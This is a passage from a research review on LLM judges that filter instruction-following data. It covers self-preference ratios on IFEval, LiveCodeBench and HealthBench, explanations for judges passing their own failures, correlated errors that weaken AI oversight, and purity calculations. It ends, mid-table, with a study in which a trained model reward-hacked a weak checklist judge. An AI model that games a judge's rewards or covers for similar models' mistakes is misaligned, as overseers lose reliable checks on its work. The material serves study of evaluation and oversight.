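| Llama 4 Scout | 70.9% | 67.7% | 79.2% | 67.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.1% | 70.6% | 77.8% | 57.9% |
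| Qwen 3 235B | 80.0% | 61.7% | 6.3% | 7.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24.1% | 18.5% | 19.9% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | 21.9% | 14.9% | 38.0% | 1.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.9% | 36.6% | 29.7% | 16.6% |

For most of the open models, ordinary leniency on IFEval is a far bigger problem than self-preference. Gemma 3 4B, the extreme case, passed 141 of its own 143 failures and 96% of unrelated models' failures, so its ratio of 1.03 is almost as high as it could be. Its overall accuracy was still 89%, because the 12 models met about 90% of the constraints.

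The prompt may have made these rates worse because it asked for verdicts without explanations. In Pan and colleagues' tests, judges were more accurate when they explained their verdicts. UltraIF's judge writes explanations, so it may catch more failures than these figures suggest.

### LiveCodeBench: large ratios, harder mistakes

On LiveCodeBench, eight of the 12 ratios are significantly above 1. GPT-5's ratio is very large because it passed only 1.9% of unrelated models' failures. It passed 38% of its own failures, about the same share as Claude Haiku 4.5 passed of its own. Llama 4 Scout's ratio is only 1.17, even though it passed 79% of its own failures.

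The interval around GPT-5's ratio is probably too narrow. Pombal and colleagues treated each failed test as independent evidence, but one bug can make a program fail many tests. With about 32 tests per problem, GPT-5's 337 failures could come from just over ten completely wrong programs. If GPT-5 wrongly judged a few of those programs correct, those errors alone could produce most of its false acceptances.

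Strong models' mistakes were also harder for the judges as a group to assess. Pombal and colleagues averaged the accuracy of all 12 judges on each response. About 65% of GPT-5's failed tests were in responses where that average was below 70%, compared with 19% of Gemma 3 4B's.

To control for difficulty, the researchers grouped responses by the judges' average accuracy and recalculated the ratios within each group. GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in four of the five groups that contained its failures, and in the fifth, the easiest, it passed none of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio was at least 1.3 in every group except the hardest, and gpt-oss-120b's was above 1 in every group except the easiest. Difficulty therefore explains some of the gap for the best models, but probably not all of it.

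A second control compared GPT-5 with one other model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. GPT-5 was 5.5 times as likely to pass its own failures as Claude Sonnet 4.5's (interval 3.1 to 12.8), and 12.3 times as likely as Qwen 3 235B's (6.5 to 39.0). Using the same tests controls for their difficulty but not for how hard the mistakes are to spot, since one program can fail through a subtle error and another by crashing.

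Another result suggests that the ratio may not simply measure a judge's preference for its own work. The ratios that Pombal and colleagues report for model families imply that gpt-oss-120b passed about 30% of GPT-5's failures, compared with 20% of its own. A judge that simply favoured its own work would have passed a larger share of its own failures. GPT-5's mistakes may have been harder to spot, or the two OpenAI models may share misunderstandings about code.

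### HealthBench: some models mark themselves down

On HealthBench, GPT-5 again had the highest ratio, 1.54, and five other judges had ratios significantly above 1. But four had ratios significantly below 1, including both Llama models, which passed their own failures less often than other models'. The Llama models' ratios barely changed when Pombal and colleagues compared them only with other low-scoring models, so unusually poor answers don't explain their low ratios.

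Other ratios crossed 1 under the same control. Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 0.90 to 1.13, and Qwen 3 235B's fell from 1.12 to 0.95. Ratios this close to 1 depend too much on the choice of comparison models to show that a judge is biased.

Pombal and colleagues also calculated how much each judge inflated its own overall score, after adjusting for the judge's general leniency. Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 extra points out of 100, and GPT-5 gave itself 4.6. All the other judges changed their own scores by less than 4 points in either direction, and several, including Gemma 3 12B and gpt-oss-120b, marked themselves down. The abstract's "up to 10 points" fairly describes the worst case but not a typical judge.

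### What supports "more than 50%"?

The abstract's best-known claim is that judges can be "more than 50% more likely" to pass a failure when it is their own. The abstract cites both IFEval and LiveCodeBench when introducing this claim, but in the main results only LiveCodeBench supports it. Six judges had ratios above 1.5 on LiveCodeBench. The highest ratio on IFEval was GPT-5's 1.47, which isn't statistically significant.

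An extra experiment on IFEval, which varied how long the models reasoned before answering, did produce ratios above 1.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio rose from 0.98 at its default setting to between 1.55 and 1.63 with more reasoning, and all of the higher ratios were significant. GPT-5's ranged from 1.47 to 1.71, with wide intervals. More reasoning therefore didn't reduce self-preference in these tests. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* (2025), which introduced the measure that Pombal and colleagues extended, reports that more reasoning did reduce it.

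A filter can improve even as its ratio rises. Suppose reasoning cut Claude's false-acceptance rate from 36% to 20% on its own failures and from 37% to 13% on other models'. Claude would catch more of its own mistakes, but its ratio would rise to 1.54. Pombal and colleagues do not report the two rates for these settings. They report that Claude's overall accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, but much of that gain must have come from fewer false rejections.

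### Formats and types of question

Pombal and colleagues also compared ways of asking for a verdict, using IFEval and the open models. Self-preference was clearly worst when the judge had to choose the better of two responses. It was lower with yes/no questions and overall scores, which produced similar levels. Asking the questions one at a time produced slightly more self-preference than asking them all at once. The researchers suggest that a narrow question may make it easier for a judge to explain away its own failure.

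That small difference is a weak reason to ask all the questions together, because judges were much less accurate that way in Pan and colleagues' tests. The problem with direct comparisons also mostly disappears when a model judges its own work, because both responses are its own and it can't mark down another model's.

On HealthBench, the researchers estimated which questions increased self-preference most. They measured the effect on the odds of a false acceptance, meaning the chance that a failure passes divided by the chance that it doesn't.

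| Type of question | Extra increase in the odds when the judge wrote the response |
|---|---|
| Communication theme | 6.5 times (interval 1.1 to 38) |
| Emergency referrals | 2.2 times (1.2 to 3.9) |
| Global health | 2.1 times (1.1 to 4.1) |
| Complex responses | 1.5 times (1.1 to 2.0) |
| Questions that describe a fault, such as "Is overly verbose" | 1.08 times (1.01 to 1.16) |

The communication result is the largest but also the least certain. HealthBench labels questions that assess communication quality, and those showed no extra self-preference, so the result doesn't show that judges favour themselves whenever a question is about tone. Questions about following instructions, which most resemble a filter's checklist, showed none either. Asking about faults had a real but very small effect, so rewording those questions would change little.

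### Committees and disagreements

Pombal and colleagues tested whether a majority vote by a committee of five models, one from each family, would reduce self-preference. The table compares each member's own ratio with the committee's ratio for that member's responses.

| Member | IFEval, alone | IFEval, committee | LiveCodeBench, alone | LiveCodeBench, committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.03 | 0.41 |
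| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 0.97 | 1.34 | 0.48 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 1.19 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 1.10 | 20.15 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.78 | 1.29 |

On LiveCodeBench, voting significantly reduced the ratio for every member except Qwen. It did not significantly change any member's ratio on IFEval, where there was little self-preference to remove.

The committee still passed GPT-5's failures about four times as often as those of unrelated models, although GPT-5 had only one of the five votes. It passed Gemma's and Llama's failures less than half as often as those of unrelated models. This is further evidence that the ratio partly measures how hard a model's mistakes are to detect. The judges also tended to accept the same failures, which limits how many of these errors a vote can correct.

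Pombal and colleagues conclude that a committee's success depends mainly on having accurate members, but the analysis they cite doesn't support this. As they describe it, the analysis predicts the average of the members' individual ratios, not the ratio of the committee's verdicts, and more accurate members had higher ratios.

The researchers also tried dropping the IFEval questions on which judges disagreed most, and self-preference fell. This could help rank models fairly, because a benchmark can do without a few questions. It is riskier in a filter. If the judges disagree about whether a response is in Shakespeare's tone and the developer drops that question, nothing checks the tone. Discarding the whole instruction would be safer, but it would remove many of the constraints that need a judge model.

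### Do other studies find the same thing?

Evidence from other tasks is mixed. The clearest evidence that models pass their own failures more often comes from Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*. They asked six small open models to check wrong answers to questions about medical images. The models didn't know who had written each answer. For all six, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the model had written it itself. That estimate accounts for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were in general, so it handles difficulty better than a simple ratio. The judges were also very lenient overall, and accepted 71% of their own wrong answers.

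In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 620 questions from doctors. Each model ranked all eight answers without knowing who wrote them. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did, and all eight judges favoured their own. Because this compares rankings of the same answer, differences in quality can't explain the result. But ranking requires a judge to compare its answer with competitors, and Pombal and colleagues found the most self-preference in that kind of format. Ansari and colleagues also had no correct ranking to check against, so a judge that disagreed with the others may sometimes have been right.

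Two studies found little or no self-preference. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026), four models accepted or rejected corrections to drafts written to checkable instructions. A model that favoured its own work should reject more corrections to it. But the models rejected 15.3% of good corrections to their own drafts, while other models rejected 20.4% of good corrections to the same drafts. The difference could be due to chance. The result is good evidence against strong self-preference on checkable constraints, although judging a correction isn't the same as spotting a failure.

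The other, *Hard2Verify* (2025), tested judges on difficult mathematics. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had the most trouble finding errors in Gemini's answers, so GPT-5's own errors were not the hardest for it to catch, despite its ratio of 20 on code. All three judges, including Claude Sonnet 4, found errors most easily in Claude's answers, which were the weakest.

Model strength may explain some of this variation. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied models from several families on nine benchmarks, mostly of reasoning and knowledge. Stronger problem solvers were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. The researchers also calculated how much using a judge would raise the share of accepted answers that are correct. Self-judging raised it least, though older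 families such as Llama 3, which includes LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, gained more from it than newer reasoning models did.

### What carries over to a filter

IFEval is the closest of the three benchmarks to a checklist filter for instructions, and it showed the smallest effects. But a program can check IFEval's constraints, so a developer doesn't need a judge model for them. HealthBench includes more subjective questions, but its medical conversations are unlike most instruction data, and a vote of models decided which verdicts were correct. None of the benchmarks uses human labels to measure self-preference on constraints such as writing in Shakespeare's tone.

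The ratio is also a poor guide to choosing a judge, because it compares how one judge treats different generators, while a developer usually has one generator and must choose between judges. GPT-5 had the highest ratio on IFEval, and Gemma 3 27B's was only 1.08. But GPT-5 passed 22% of its own failures, while Gemma passed 88% of the failures from unrelated models. If GPT-5 writes the responses, replacing it with Gemma as the judge to avoid self-preference would probably let through far more faulty ones. The most important figure for a self-judging filter is the model's false-acceptance rate on its own output.

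Pombal and colleagues trained no models, so their study can't show whether this amount of self-preference harms a model trained on the filtered data. They also didn't test LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, which An and colleagues used to judge its own responses. The closest models they tested, Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, are newer and much larger. On IFEval, neither showed statistically significant self-preference, but they passed 71% and 79% of their own failures.

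## Why would a model misjudge its own work?

Suppose a user asks for a sonnet, a poem of fourteen lines with a set rhyme scheme, and a model writes fourteen lines that don't rhyme. The same model then judges the response and answers yes to "Is the response a sonnet?" This kind of mistake has four main explanations, and each leads to a different prediction.

| Explanation | Why the judge passes the poem | Prediction |
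|---|---|---|
| Recognition | It recognizes the poem as its own and favours it | It would be stricter if it couldn't tell who wrote the poem |
| Predictability | It favours wording that it finds easy to predict | It would be just as lenient towards another model's poem in similar wording |
| Better output | The poem is good enough that the missing rhymes are easy to overlook | Independent judges would overlook them too |
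| Shared misunderstanding | It wrongly treats rhyme as optional in a sonnet | It would pass any unrhymed fourteen-line poem, including one by a person |

More than one of these explanations can be true. Research in 2024 focused on recognition and predictability. Later studies with better controls found that much of the apparent favouritism came from models being poor judges of answers to questions they had got wrong themselves, whoever wrote the answers.

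### Does the model recognize its own text?

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a small Llama 2 model summarize 2,000 news articles. They then showed each model one of its own summaries alongside one of the same article by another model or a person, and asked in separate prompts which summary it had written and which was better. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

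The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each to recognize its own summaries. With 500 training examples, both became more than 90% accurate. The better a model recognized its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them, and the relationship was roughly linear.

To check whether fine-tuning had created this link, Panickssery and colleagues trained other copies on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels. Those copies showed the same relationship between recognition and preference. The researchers take this as evidence that the link isn't a side effect of training. But some third property, such as how confidently a model chooses between any two summaries, could move both scores together. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference, and they didn't check which summaries were better.

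Recognition is also harder in a filter, which usually shows the judge one response at a time. When Panickssery and colleagues showed the models single summaries, only GPT-4 could tell its own from others' with meaningful accuracy, and it very rarely identified any text as its own. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), models asked which of ten models had written a text did about as well as guessing. When asked only whether they had written it themselves, they nearly always answered no.

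Other researchers have found that some models can recognize their own text. One study reviewed in *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) found this in Llama-3-8B-Instruct across several tasks. That model is closely related to the 8B judge in UltraIF, so the judge might recognize its own text too. A model might also respond to its own style without being able to report that it wrote the text.

### Telling the judge who wrote the text

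*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separated authorship from wording. Ten current models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each made 30 selections of 20 items from the same list of 200 one-sentence story ideas. The models then scored all the selections from 1 to 7. Because every model used the same sentences, a judge couldn't recognize its own selections by their phrasing. The selections were still distinctive enough that a simple classifier could identify which model had made one 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

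Without labels, Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than other models', and Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. But nearly every judge scored Kimi's selections highly. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, the average self-preference was 0.003 points, excluding two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. Including them raised the average to 0.18 points, though the researchers found no significant self-preference in another analysis of all ten judges.

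The researchers then labeled each selection as the judge's own or another language model's, and half of the labels were false. The same selection scored 0.43 points higher when it was labeled as the judge's own, and the true author made no significant difference. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labeled as their own.

In a second experiment, on research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a 10-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. Chae and colleagues didn't test instruction following, so the label's effect on a yes/no question about a constraint is unknown.

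A filter can easily avoid such labels, as UltraIF does. But if a developer asks a model to check its answer later in the same conversation, the conversation shows that the model wrote the answer, and the verdict may be more lenient.

### Does the judge favour predictable text?

A judge might favour its own writing without recognizing it, simply because the wording is familiar. Researchers measure familiarity with perplexity, which is lower when a model finds a text easier to predict:

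perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token).

If a model gives every token in a text a probability of one in four, the text's perplexity is 4. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, because the model mostly generates tokens to which it gives a high probability.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared eight models' judgments with people's votes on which of two responses was better. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own response, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. This gap was the largest of the eight. It may overstate GPT-4's bias, because people chose GPT-4's response in 88% of these pairs, and some of the few votes against it may have been careless or unusual.

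Wataoka and colleagues then grouped the pairs by how much more predictable one response was to the judge. Most of the six open models tended to choose the more predictable response, and four did so more strongly than people did. For four of the six, it made little difference whether the judge had written the response. The researchers conclude that self-preference is mostly a preference for familiar text. But they couldn't measure how predictable the responses were to GPT-4, so they couldn't test this explanation on the model with the largest gap.

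Newer evidence supports part of their conclusion. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four model families compare responses. No judge compared its own responses, but some came from other models in its family. Judges gave their own family's responses 6.7 percentage points more support than other judges did. They also predicted those responses much better, giving each token about twice the probability on average. Adjusting for predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61% but didn't eliminate it. The researchers caution that this doesn't prove predictability caused the preference.

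Chae and colleagues argue against familiarity as an explanation because the models they used as judges did not favour their own characteristic selections. But their experiment removed differences in wording, which are central to the perplexity explanation, so it is weak evidence against that explanation.

Wataoka et al. and Awuni et al. both asked judges to choose between two responses. Familiar wording may have less influence on a judge that only has to decide whether a poem rhymes. If predictability does affect such verdicts, a filter would tend to miss failures with predictable wording and catch those with unusual wording, even when a related model wrote them.

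### Is the model's own output better?

A model that prefers its own answers may be right. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested this on mathematics, factual questions and programming, where answers are objectively right or wrong. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others. Stronger models preferred their own answers more often, and those preferences were usually correct. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B was right 97% of the time when it chose its own answer and only one of the two answers was correct.

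But when only the other model's answer was correct, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own 86% of the time. The two figures are compatible because Qwen2.5-72B was rarely the one that was wrong. Stronger models tended to choose their own answers more often when those answers were wrong, but they did this less when they wrote out their reasoning before the verdict.

A judge can only falsely accept a response that has failed, so better output can't fully explain false acceptances. But a strong model's failures may be harder to spot. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 generators with 15 judges and found that weak generators made more surface errors, such as self-contradictions, which judges caught easily. A different judge might therefore not catch many more of a strong model's mistakes.

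### How much self-preference survives a control?

A model's wrong answers tend to come from the questions it finds hardest, and it is likely to be a poor judge of any answer to those questions. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, built a control for this. They began with cases where the judge's own answer was worse than a competing answer, and measured how likely the judge was to vote for its own. Then they replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the competing one, and measured again:

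excess self-preference = probability of voting for its own worse answer − probability of voting for another model's worse answer.

If a judge votes for its own wrong answers 50% of the time and for other models' wrong answers 45% of the time, the difference is only 5 percentage points.

The researchers applied this control to four earlier experiments, including those of Panickssery and Chen, using 37,448 comparisons. On average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference also appeared when the judge voted on another model's worse answer. Only 10.4% was excess, and half of the results lost statistical significance. The average hides large differences between judges:

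| Judge | Task | Votes for own worse answer | Excess, in percentage points | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics (MATH500) | 32.9% | −4.7 | 129 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics (MATH500) | 54.1% | +20.0 | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU) | 65.4% | +23.3 | 58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General requests (AlpacaEval) | 39.1% | +6.8 | 2,038 |
| Gemma 2 9B | General requests (AlpacaEval) | 43.5% | +22.9 | 324 |
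| GPT-4 | News summaries (XSUM) | 47.2% | −22.8 | 104 |

The last row uses one of the two article sets in Panickssery and colleagues' study. With the control, GPT-4 was less likely to vote for its own worse summaries than for other models' worse summaries. The results were similar on the other set and for GPT-3.5. This undermines the early evidence that these models unfairly favoured summaries they recognized, although GPT-5 decided which summaries were worse and its judgments may have been biased.

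Some judges, especially larger ones, still showed clear excess self-preference. The cause is uncertain. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) reversed most of one model's unjustified votes for itself by altering its internal activity, but this also reversed many justified ones, so they hadn't isolated a separate signal for favouritism. Roytburg and colleagues retested whether reasoning before the verdict reduces self-preference and got inconsistent results, with Qwen models seeming to favour themselves more.

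Roytburg and colleagues attribute the 89.6% to the judges' uncertainty on hard questions. The cause matters for ranking models fairly, because an uncertain judge may treat competitors' responses the same way as its own. It matters less for a filter, because a faulty response can pass whether the judge is uncertain or favors its own work. A filter's judge also can't find the fault by comparing the response with a better one.

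### When the judge shares the misunderstanding

Some judges may be confident but wrong. A judge that treats rhyme as optional in a sonnet will pass its own unrhymed poem even if it has no bias towards its own work.

Jin and colleagues found strong evidence of this kind of error. The six models they tested were more likely to accept their own wrong answers about medical images than other models' wrong answers. When the models answered the questions again without seeing their earlier answers, the new answer repeated the original mistake or was compatible with it in 79.0% of cases.

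This suggests another explanation for the models' leniency towards their own answers. Suppose a model mistakes a cyst for a tumour. It will accept its own answer, "tumour", and may reject another model's equally wrong answer, "abscess". That looks like self-preference, but the model would also accept "tumour" from another model. The researchers adjusted for how convincing each model's errors were overall, but that doesn't rule out this explanation.

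The self-preference ratio has the same weakness. Suppose a judge passes every unrhymed "sonnet" and catches every other kind of failure. If unrhymed sonnets make up 40% of its own failures but only 10% of other models' failures, its ratio is

0.40 ÷ 0.10 = 4.

Yet the judge treats every author alike. A high ratio therefore doesn't prove favouritism.

Roytburg and colleagues partly addressed this problem by repeating their analysis with only answers from other models that made the same mistake as the judge's own answer. The results were similar but less precise, so shared mistakes may not explain all of the excess they found.

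Asking a model to define a sonnet won't reliably reveal the misunderstanding. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) documents models that define a concept correctly but fail to apply it when they classify, write or edit examples. A model could describe the rhyme scheme and still approve a poem that lacks it. However, a model might also write bad sonnets but recognize that they are bad, in which case self-judging would work well.

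Filtering can increase the proportion of failures that come from a misunderstanding the generator and judge share, because the judge misses these while catching many of the others. Suppose 30 of 100 sonnets are faulty. Twenty have slips, such as a missing line, and ten don't rhyme because the model treats rhyme as optional. If the judge catches 80% of the slips and none of the unrhymed poems, 4 sonnets with slips and 10 unrhymed ones get through. Unrhymed poems were a third of the faulty sonnets before filtering and are 71% afterward.

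### Would a judge from another family make the same mistake?

A judge from another model family may not share a particular misunderstanding, but different models make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

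Some of this overlap probably comes from tempting wrong options or mistakes in the answer key. But models also agreed on wrong answers more often if they came from the same company or were more accurate. On the smaller leaderboard, coming from the same company raised agreement by about 2 percentage points. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreement rose by about 13.5 points. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from another company, Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

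Kim and colleagues also used some of the models as judges, marking an answer correct if it matched the judge's own. The judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because they accepted wrong answers they had also given. The effect was larger for models from the same company or family as the judge, but it also appeared in others.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested a format closer to a filter's, in which nine judges decided without an answer key whether other models' written answers were correct. They separately measured how much more similar each pair of models' mistakes were than would be expected by chance, given the models' accuracy.

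All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. The adjusted correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, with UltraIF's small judge, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, at the top. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version.

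Goel and colleagues didn't show that similar mistakes caused the higher marks. They did find, across 130 models, that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable, even between models from different developers. A developer who switches to a strong judge from another company may therefore gain less independence than expected.

Evidence from checklists is more encouraging. The three leading judges that Peng and colleagues compared shared only 16% to 21% of their errors on average. That is still probably more than chance would produce, since two judges that each got 8% of questions wrong independently would share about 4% of their combined errors.

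These figures aren't directly comparable with the 60% from multiple-choice questions, where two models can choose different wrong options, because two judges that are both wrong about a yes/no question always agree. A developer needs to know how often a second judge also passes the failures that the generator passed when judging its own work. None of these studies measured that for ordinary writing instructions.

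### An experiment to tell the explanations apart

Researchers could separate the four explanations by testing how judges respond when different models make the same mistake. They would first collect responses from several models and have human experts check each constraint. They would then sort the failures by type to match one model's unrhymed sonnet with another's. Each judge would see one response and one evaluation question at a time, with nothing to indicate the author.

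For the sonnet, four comparisons would be most useful:

| Comparison | Result | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's own unrhymed poem and another model's, both equally predictable to the judge | It passes its own more often | Recognition |
| Two unrhymed poems by other models, one more predictable than the other | It passes the predictable one more often | Predictability |
| Two of the judge's own poems, one with a mistake that people often miss and one with an obvious mistake | It passes the one with the subtle mistake more often | Better output |
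| Two poems by other models, one with a mistake the judge often makes and one with a mistake it rarely makes, both equally easy for people to spot | It passes the familiar mistake more often | Shared misunderstanding |

The first comparison would be the hardest to arrange, because a model's own text is usually the most predictable to it. The researchers would have to discard many pairs to find close matches. They could also repeat each test with true and false labels for the poem's author, to see whether the labels change the judge's verdict.

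The experiment would need about 290 failures in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false-acceptance rates of 20% and 30%. If models break 10% of constraints, people would have to check about 2,900 constraints to find enough failures for one group.

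## How do judging errors reach the dataset and the trained model?

A short formula estimates how many faulty responses get through a filter in a single pass. Errors are harder to predict over repeated rounds of training, because each round's model writes, and sometimes judges, the next round's data.

### From error rates to purity

Purity is the share of accepted responses that truly meet every constraint. For a filter that keeps a response only if every answer is yes, it depends on four quantities:

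- *k*, the number of constraints in the instruction
- *p*, the chance that the generator meets a constraint
- *s*, the chance that the judge passes a constraint that the response meets
- *f*, the judge's false-acceptance rate

For a single constraint, the response meets it and passes with probability *ps*. It breaks the constraint and still passes with probability (1 − *p*)*f*. Among the responses that pass, the share that meet the constraint is therefore *ps* ÷ (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). If the constraints are independent, these shares multiply:

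purity = [*ps* ÷ (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)]ᵏ.

The table is based on four constraints, a generator that meets each one 90% of the time, and a judge that passes 95% of the constraints that are met. These rates and the false-acceptance rates in the table are illustrative assumptions, not measurements.

| Judge | False-acceptance rate | Responses that pass | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | 100% | 66% |
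| Strict | 10% | 56% | 95% |
| Strict, with a self-preference ratio of 1.5 | 15% | 57% | 93% |
| Lenient | 30% | 61% | 87% |
| Lenient, with a self-preference ratio of 1.5 | 45% | 66% | 81% |
| Passes 95% of constraints, met or not | 95% | 81% | 66% |

In the last row, *s* and *f* are equal, so they cancel out. The judge discards 19% of the responses, but purity is the same as with no filter. Gemma 3 27B may have come close to this on IFEval, where it passed 95% of its own failures.

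Self-preference raises the share of faulty data by almost half for both judges, from 4.5% to 6.7% for the strict one and from 13% to 19% for the lenient one. But a strict judge with self-preference still produces a purer dataset (93%) than a lenient judge without it (87%). The lenient judges also pass more responses, so a developer who looks only at the pass rate would choose the worse filter.

False rejections shrink the dataset but have little effect on its purity. If the strict judge passed only 75% of met constraints, purity would fall by about one percentage point, to 94%, and only 22% of responses would pass.

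Leniency reduces purity more when checklists are longer. With eight constraints, purity is 91% for the strict judge and 76% for the lenient one, before accounting for any self-preference.

### When one cause produces both errors

The formula assumes that failing one constraint doesn't change the chance of failing another, which Vasileva's tests roughly support. It also assumes that the judge is equally likely to miss any failure. A misunderstanding shared by the generator and the judge violates the second assumption, because it causes both the failure and the wrong verdict.

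Suppose a developer measures the strict judge's false-acceptance rate on ordinary slips, gets 10%, and expects 95% purity. But one instruction in ten contains a constraint that the model misreads. Every response to those instructions breaks the constraint, and the judge always marks it as met. Purity is then 85%, and about three quarters of the faulty responses that the judge accepts break a misread constraint. The share of instructions with a misread constraint also rises, from 10% of the original set to 11% of the accepted data, because one of their constraints always passes.

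Asking the same judge twice won't fix this. Suppose a response is kept only if the lenient judge accepts it both times. If the judge's errors were independent between runs, its false-acceptance rate would fall from 30% to 9%, and purity would rise from 87% to 96%. If it mostly repeats its errors, as GPT-5 mini did, purity stays close to 87%.

Generating more responses per instruction can let more faulty ones into the dataset. Suppose the generator always meets three of an instruction's four constraints but can never meet the fourth. The lenient judge passes each response about 26% of the time. If the developer generates eight responses and keeps one that passes, and the judge's errors are independent, a faulty response enters the dataset 91% of the time. Extra attempts help with instructions the generator can sometimes follow, but they also add faulty responses to instructions it can't follow.

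### What happens over several rounds

Repeating the process can shrink an error or spread it. Suppose a model makes a particular mistake in 10% of its responses, and training on the accepted responses makes the next model repeat their proportions exactly. Each round then multiplies the odds of the mistake by

share of faulty responses that pass ÷ share of correct responses that pass.

| Faulty responses that pass | Correct responses that pass | Mistake after 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds |
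|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 95% | 3.4% | 0.3% | Under 0.1% |
| 95% | 95% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 95% | 80% | 12% | 16% | 38% |

Even a lenient judge can nearly eliminate a mistake that it catches more often than not. A mistake it can't detect stays as common as it was before filtering, and a mistake becomes more common only if the judge accepts responses containing it at a higher rate than correct ones. This could happen if padded answers look more complete to the judge than concise ones.

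In practice, a trained model doesn't reproduce the proportions in its data exactly. Preference training and reinforcement learning can also make a model's responses very different from the data it starts with, because they reward whatever the judge scores highest.

### Training against a checklist judge

The most detailed evidence on how judging errors build up comes from reinforcement learning. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions. A separate model judged each response against a checklist, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria it marked as met. The trained model did not judge its own work, but it kept adapting to the judge for hundreds of steps, so judging errors should do more damage than they would if a judge filtered a dataset once.

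The researchers compared a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. They checked both against a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which had no influence on training. Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria that the training judge had started marking as met. They counted a verdict as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it.

| Training judge | Subject | New credits that the whole panel rejected |
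|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Medicine | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend |
| gpt-oss-120b | Science | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

The rising share alone doesn't show that the model was getting worse, since it would also rise if real improvements ran out. But scores on HealthBench, which wasn't used in training, did fall. The model trained with the weak medical judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. The one trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. Training with even the weak judge left the model better than it started, though stopping earlier would have given a better result.

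Mahmoud and colleagues also list error rates for each judge before training. They give GPT-4o-mini's false-positive rate as 10.3% in medicine and 19.8% in science. In each field, the false-positive, false-negative and agreement rates add up to 100%, so the false-positive rate is a share of all verdicts, not of unmet criteria.

Other results in the study suggest that the starting model met about 30% of the criteria. If so, GPT-4o-mini wrongly passed about 15% of the unmet criteria in medicine and 28% in science. Because most of the criteria were unmet, the judge had many chances to make this mistake. Roughly 31% of the medical criteria it passed, and 44% of the scientific ones, would have been unmet before training began. The same problem arises in filtering when the instructions are too hard for the model that generates the responses.

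#### Three ways to pass a failure

The researchers sorted 53,447 wrong credits into three types. The examples below are illustrative and use the request for Chinese books.

| Type | Share | What the judge does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial compound | 36.0% | Accepts part of a requirement as the whole | The user wants an author and a date for each book, and the response gives only authors |
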